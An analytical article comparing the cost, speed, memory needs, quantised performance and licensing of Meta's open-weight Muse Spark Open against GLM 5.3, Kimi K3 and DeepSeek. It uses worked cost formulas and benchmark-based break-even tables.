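In the week of its release, Muse Spark Open cost less than half as much per task as GLM 5.3 or Kimi K3 and generated text faster than either, according to figures that Aleinikov credits to Artificial Analysis. Cost and speed are the best reasons to choose Meta's model over these two Chinese models, which scored five or six points higher on the Intelligence Index. They are weaker reasons to choose it over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the same index score as Muse Spark Open and, according to Doubleword's *Open-weight models, wholesale prices*, costs about a tenth as much per token.

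| | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $0.84 | $2.01 | $2.00 |
| Output speed (tokens per second) | 102 | 67 | 43 |
| Price per million input tokens | $1.25 | $1.40 | $3.00 |
| Price per million output tokens | $4.25 | $4.40 | $15.00 |

The token prices for Muse Spark Open come from ModelIndex's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026), which found the same price at all five hosts it listed the day after release. The Chinese models' prices come from AnotherWrapper's *GLM-5.3 vs Kimi K3*.

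### Why similar prices lead to different bills

Muse Spark Open and GLM 5.3 have almost the same token prices, but a task costs 2.4 times as much on GLM 5.3. Aleinikov attributes this to Muse Spark Open writing about half as many tokens. Most of a reasoning model's output is reasoning that the user may never read. According to shayanspiel's *Is GLM-5.2 cheaper than the frontier?*, the older GLM 5.2 writes 43,000 tokens per index task, including 37,000 for reasoning.

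An agent also runs up a bill for reading. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, including every file and command result. Many hosts give a discount on the part they have already processed, which they call cached input. The cost of a job is then:

C = (p_new × N + p_cached × K + p_out × O) / 1,000,000

N, K and O are the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens, and each p is the matching price per million tokens. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 40 steps. At each step, the model writes 1,000 tokens and its tools return another 1,000. Four of the five hosts on ModelIndex charge $0.15 per million cached tokens for Muse Spark Open, while Doubleword charges $0.28 for GLM 5.3.

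| | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3, same tokens | GLM 5.3, writing twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 88,000 | 88,000 | 127,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 1,872,000 | 1,872,000 | 2,613,000 |
| Output tokens | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Cost of the job | $0.56 | $0.82 | $1.26 |

The job is invented, but it costs 2.2 times as much in the last column as in the first, which is close to the real difference. Extra writing costs money when the model produces it and again at every later step, when the model has to reread it. Without a discount for cached input, the Muse Spark Open job would cost $2.62, and Nebius, the fifth host on the list, shows no cached price.

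Kimi K3 shows the opposite effect. AnotherWrapper adds each model's input and output prices and concludes that GLM 5.3 is 68% cheaper than Kimi K3, yet the two models cost almost the same per task. Kimi K3 must therefore use less than half as many tokens as GLM 5.3, unless its price for cached tokens is unusually low.

Artificial Analysis's results for earlier models make the October figures more believable, because Meta's model already used fewer tokens, though the saving was smaller than in October. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted 94 million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.1 over the whole index and 141 million for GLM 5.2, which had about the same score. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*, a task cost $0.26 on Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.37 on GLM 5.2.

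Part of the October saving may come from running Muse Spark Open at xhigh effort, if the Chinese models ran at max as usual. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at max on version 5 of the index. GLM 5.3 also has adjustable effort, so it might match Muse Spark Open's score for less than $2.01.

The $0.84 figure also applies only to version 4.3 of the index, and a new version can change the cost per task considerably. Artificial Analysis put the cost of Muse Spark 1.3, a closed model with the same token prices, at $0.55 per task at xhigh effort in September and $2.39 at max effort by late November. On the two tests where the firm compared the settings, max used 28% and 62% more reasoning than xhigh, which is far too little to explain a fourfold rise. Harder and longer tasks probably account for most of the increase.

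If Muse Spark Open's cost rose in the same way, several models are now better value. Artificial Analysis reported in November that the 1017 edition of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the two best open-weight models when version 5 came out, cost $0.60 per task. Buyers who don't need the weights can also choose closed models. Meta's Muse Ember costs $0.14 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 on version 5, costs $1.27.

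The cost gap with GLM 5.3 also narrows for work that can wait. Doubleword halves GLM 5.3's price for batch jobs, which it completes within 24 hours, but gives no batch discount on Muse Spark Open. For a job such as summarising documents overnight, GLM 5.3 could write nearly twice as much as Muse Spark Open and cost no more. Batch processing would not suit an agent that needs 40 replies in a row, because each reply could take up to 24 hours.

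### When the weaker model is the better buy

A cheap attempt that fails still costs money, and so does the time someone spends finding and undoing the damage. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a piece of investor research, includes both costs in its comparison of models and puts the cost of a failure at $17. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and costs a further F when it fails, and the user keeps trying until it works, the expected cost of a completed task is:

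(c + F × (1 − p)) / p

When a program can check the result automatically, F is close to zero and Muse Spark Open is usually cheaper per completed task. At the DeepSWE pass rates in Meta's table (60% for Muse Spark Open and 67% for GLM 5.3), a completed task would cost $1.40 on Muse Spark Open and $3.00 on GLM 5.3. Muse Spark Open would lose this advantage if its pass rate fell below 42% of GLM 5.3's, which does happen on very hard work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where Amazon reported scores of 1.0% for Muse Spark Open and 5.7% for GLM 5.3, each success would cost about $84 and $35 respectively, though both figures are rough because there were so few successes.

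When a person has to deal with each failure, the cost advantage shifts quickly to GLM 5.3. The table shows how much a failure can cost before GLM 5.3 becomes cheaper, based on $0.84 and $2.01 per attempt.

| Source of pass rates | Muse Spark Open | GLM 5.3 | Break-even cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1, Meta's table | 60% | 67% | $9.20 |
| DeepSWE, Amazon's table | 56.6% | 69.5% | $4.30 |
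| AutomationBench-AA, independent | 49.7% | 62.2% | $3.80 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's table | 28.1% | 44.3% | $1.20 |

If an engineer earns $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, GLM 5.3 is the better buy even on Meta's figures once a failure takes more than about nine minutes to resolve. At PitchBook's figure of $17, GLM 5.3 is the better buy in every row.

These amounts are rough, because $0.84 and $2.01 are averages over the whole index. If a coding task uses five times as many tokens on both models, the break-even cost is five times as high. The formula also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, but a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again.

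A team with good automatic tests could use both models, trying Muse Spark Open first and passing its failures to GLM 5.3. At Meta's pass rates, this would cost an average of $1.64 per task, compared with $2.01 for GLM 5.3 alone, and would normally complete more tasks.

### Speed

Muse Spark Open writes about 1.5 times as fast as GLM 5.3 and needs about half as many tokens, so it should finish in roughly a third of the time. At 102 tokens a second, it would write a 50,000-token answer in about eight minutes, while GLM 5.3 would need 25 minutes to write 100,000 tokens at 67 a second.

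Those speeds depend on the host and how busy it is. Kimi K3 ran at about 62 tokens a second in July, when it was new, and at 43 in October. On Muse Spark Open's first day, ModelIndex recorded 100% uptime at two hosts but 86.1% at Fireworks. The lower figure may only reflect launch-day problems.

Muse Spark 1.3 generates text quickly, but at max effort it takes 15.3 minutes per index task, compared with a median of 12.7 minutes for models in its price range. It takes longer because it writes nearly twice as much as the typical model in that range.

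### Memory and the Mac tests

The memory needed to hold a model's weights, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* gives GLM 5.3 744 billion parameters, slightly fewer than Muse Spark Open's 816 billion.

| Model | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 1,490 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB |
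| Muse Spark Open | 1,630 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Qwen3.8 | 4,800 GB | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger, and a running model needs extra memory for the conversation. Aleinikov estimates that Muse Spark Open needs at least 700 GB of graphics memory at 4 bits. Aleinikov also calculates that GLM 5.3 at 8 bits fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, while Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one server with eight of the newer B200s. Muse Spark Open is therefore far easier to host than Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8 but has no advantage over GLM 5.3.

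Meta's launch post presents the model as the first in its class to run on a desktop, using two Apple Mac Studios. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) explains how. Each Mac Studio has up to 512 GB of memory, and the 4-bit version of Muse Spark Open takes up about 493 GB. That leaves too little room for the calculations, so Apple split the model across machines connected by Thunderbolt cables. At the same number of bits per parameter, GLM 5.3 would take up about 450 GB, so it would also fit in the memory of two such Macs.

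Macs can divide the work in two ways. In pipeline parallelism, one Mac runs the first half of the model's layers and passes the result to a second Mac, which runs the rest. In tensor parallelism, every Mac computes part of each layer, so the machines work at the same time but must exchange results constantly.

In Apple's tests, two machines produced 24.99 tokens a second and four produced 36.73, according to KMUG's Korean report *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026). Doubling the hardware raised the speed by 47%.

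Memory speed limits how fast the model can generate text. Its 42 billion active parameters take up about 25 GB at this level of compression, and the chip can read 1.2 TB a second, so a single machine could generate at most about 47 tokens a second. Four machines sharing the reading could in theory reach almost 190. The measured speeds are much lower, which suggests that the Macs spend most of their time on other work, such as exchanging results.

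Apple rightly says that 36 tokens a second is faster than people read, but an agent's user has to wait for the whole job. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.2 alternatives* (2026) reports that the closed model on which Muse Spark Open is based used 30,430 output tokens per index task. Generating that many tokens would take 20 minutes on two Macs, 14 minutes on four Macs, and 5 minutes at the hosted speed of 102 tokens a second.

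The test was also short. The model read 8,192 tokens of context and then generated 128 tokens, about five seconds of output on two machines. The 40-step agent in the earlier example would exceed that context before its first step and reach 88,000 tokens by its last. Apple acknowledges that coding agents often need large contexts and also tested at 65,536 tokens, but its headline speeds are for 8,192.

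### Whether the benchmark scores apply to the 4-bit version

Apple's measurements of speed, waiting time and power use don't show whether the compressed model is as capable as the original. Meta's native format uses 16 bits per parameter, and storing the parameters in 4 bits rounds them off. This often causes little loss on short questions, but small losses can add up in a long agent job. If rounding raised the chance of a fatal mistake at each step from 1% to 1.2%, the chance of completing 40 steps would fall from 67% to 62%.

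A drop of that size would be over half the gap between Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench, so Meta's scores are a reasonable estimate for the 4-bit version, but only an estimate. A drop could also affect people who use a hosted version instead of running the model on a Mac. Of the five hosts on ModelIndex, Baseten and Nebius serve 4-bit weights, and the other three do not state their format. Running Terminal-Bench on both versions in the same harness would measure the difference.

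Meta tried the desktop version on real work. It used its Muse Code agent to fix bugs and add features in Ice Cubes, an open-source iPhone app for the social network Mastodon. It also had the model use the video editor DaVinci Resolve to search footage for the best moments and crop them for vertical screens. These trials show that the set-up can complete such jobs, but Meta gives no success rate or completion times.

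### Lambert's case for adoption

Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open below the best Chinese models but above GLM 5.2. The comparison with GLM 5.2 matters most to Lambert's forecast of adoption, because Lambert considers it the first model that made open-weight agents practical for open-ended work. A model better than GLM 5.2 is "good enough" for many companies even if it is not the best.

Lambert also observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, although the Chinese models are usually released first. Demand was also growing, with hosting companies expanding and businesses wanting models they could control and customise. If users continue to prefer Western models, Muse Spark Open could find many users despite DeepSeek's much lower price. That preference would not help it against a stronger American model such as Amazon's Ergo.

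Lambert's main doubt is the licence, which has complicated terms that no court has tested. It allows companies to use the model for internal research and applications. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the rest, as almost everyone ignored the labelling rule in Meta's earlier Llama licence. He also expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. Licences have not decided which models succeed so far, but Lambert thinks Meta is taking an unnecessary risk. A cautious legal department could easily prefer GLM 5.3. Aleinikov describes its terms as practically those of the permissive MIT licence for any company with revenue below $10 billion. Kimi K3 has a $20 million threshold similar to Meta's.

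### Downloads and users' reports

Early on 16 October, ModelIndex showed 402 downloads and 296 likes for Muse Spark Open on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The model had been out for less than a day, so these numbers are weak evidence of lasting adoption. Downloads are also a poor measure of use for a model this large, because a hosting company may download it once and serve thousands of customers, while a hobbyist may download it and find it too large for their hardware. Figures for tokens served would be much more informative. Doubleword, which was not among Meta's launch partners, has since added the model, a small sign that hosts expect demand.

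Developers' accounts can reveal things that benchmarks miss. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach sensibly kept a familiar harness and changed only the model behind it. Kimi K3 felt very slow at first, even though Artificial Analysis had measured a respectable 62 tokens a second. Users notice the total wait, including the time a model spends reasoning before it does anything visible.

A single developer's trial is much less useful for deciding which model is more capable. If a developer gave Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3 ten programming tasks each, and their true success rates were the 60% and 68% that Meta reported on DeepSWE, Muse Spark Open would solve at least as many tasks as Kimi K3 about 44% of the time.
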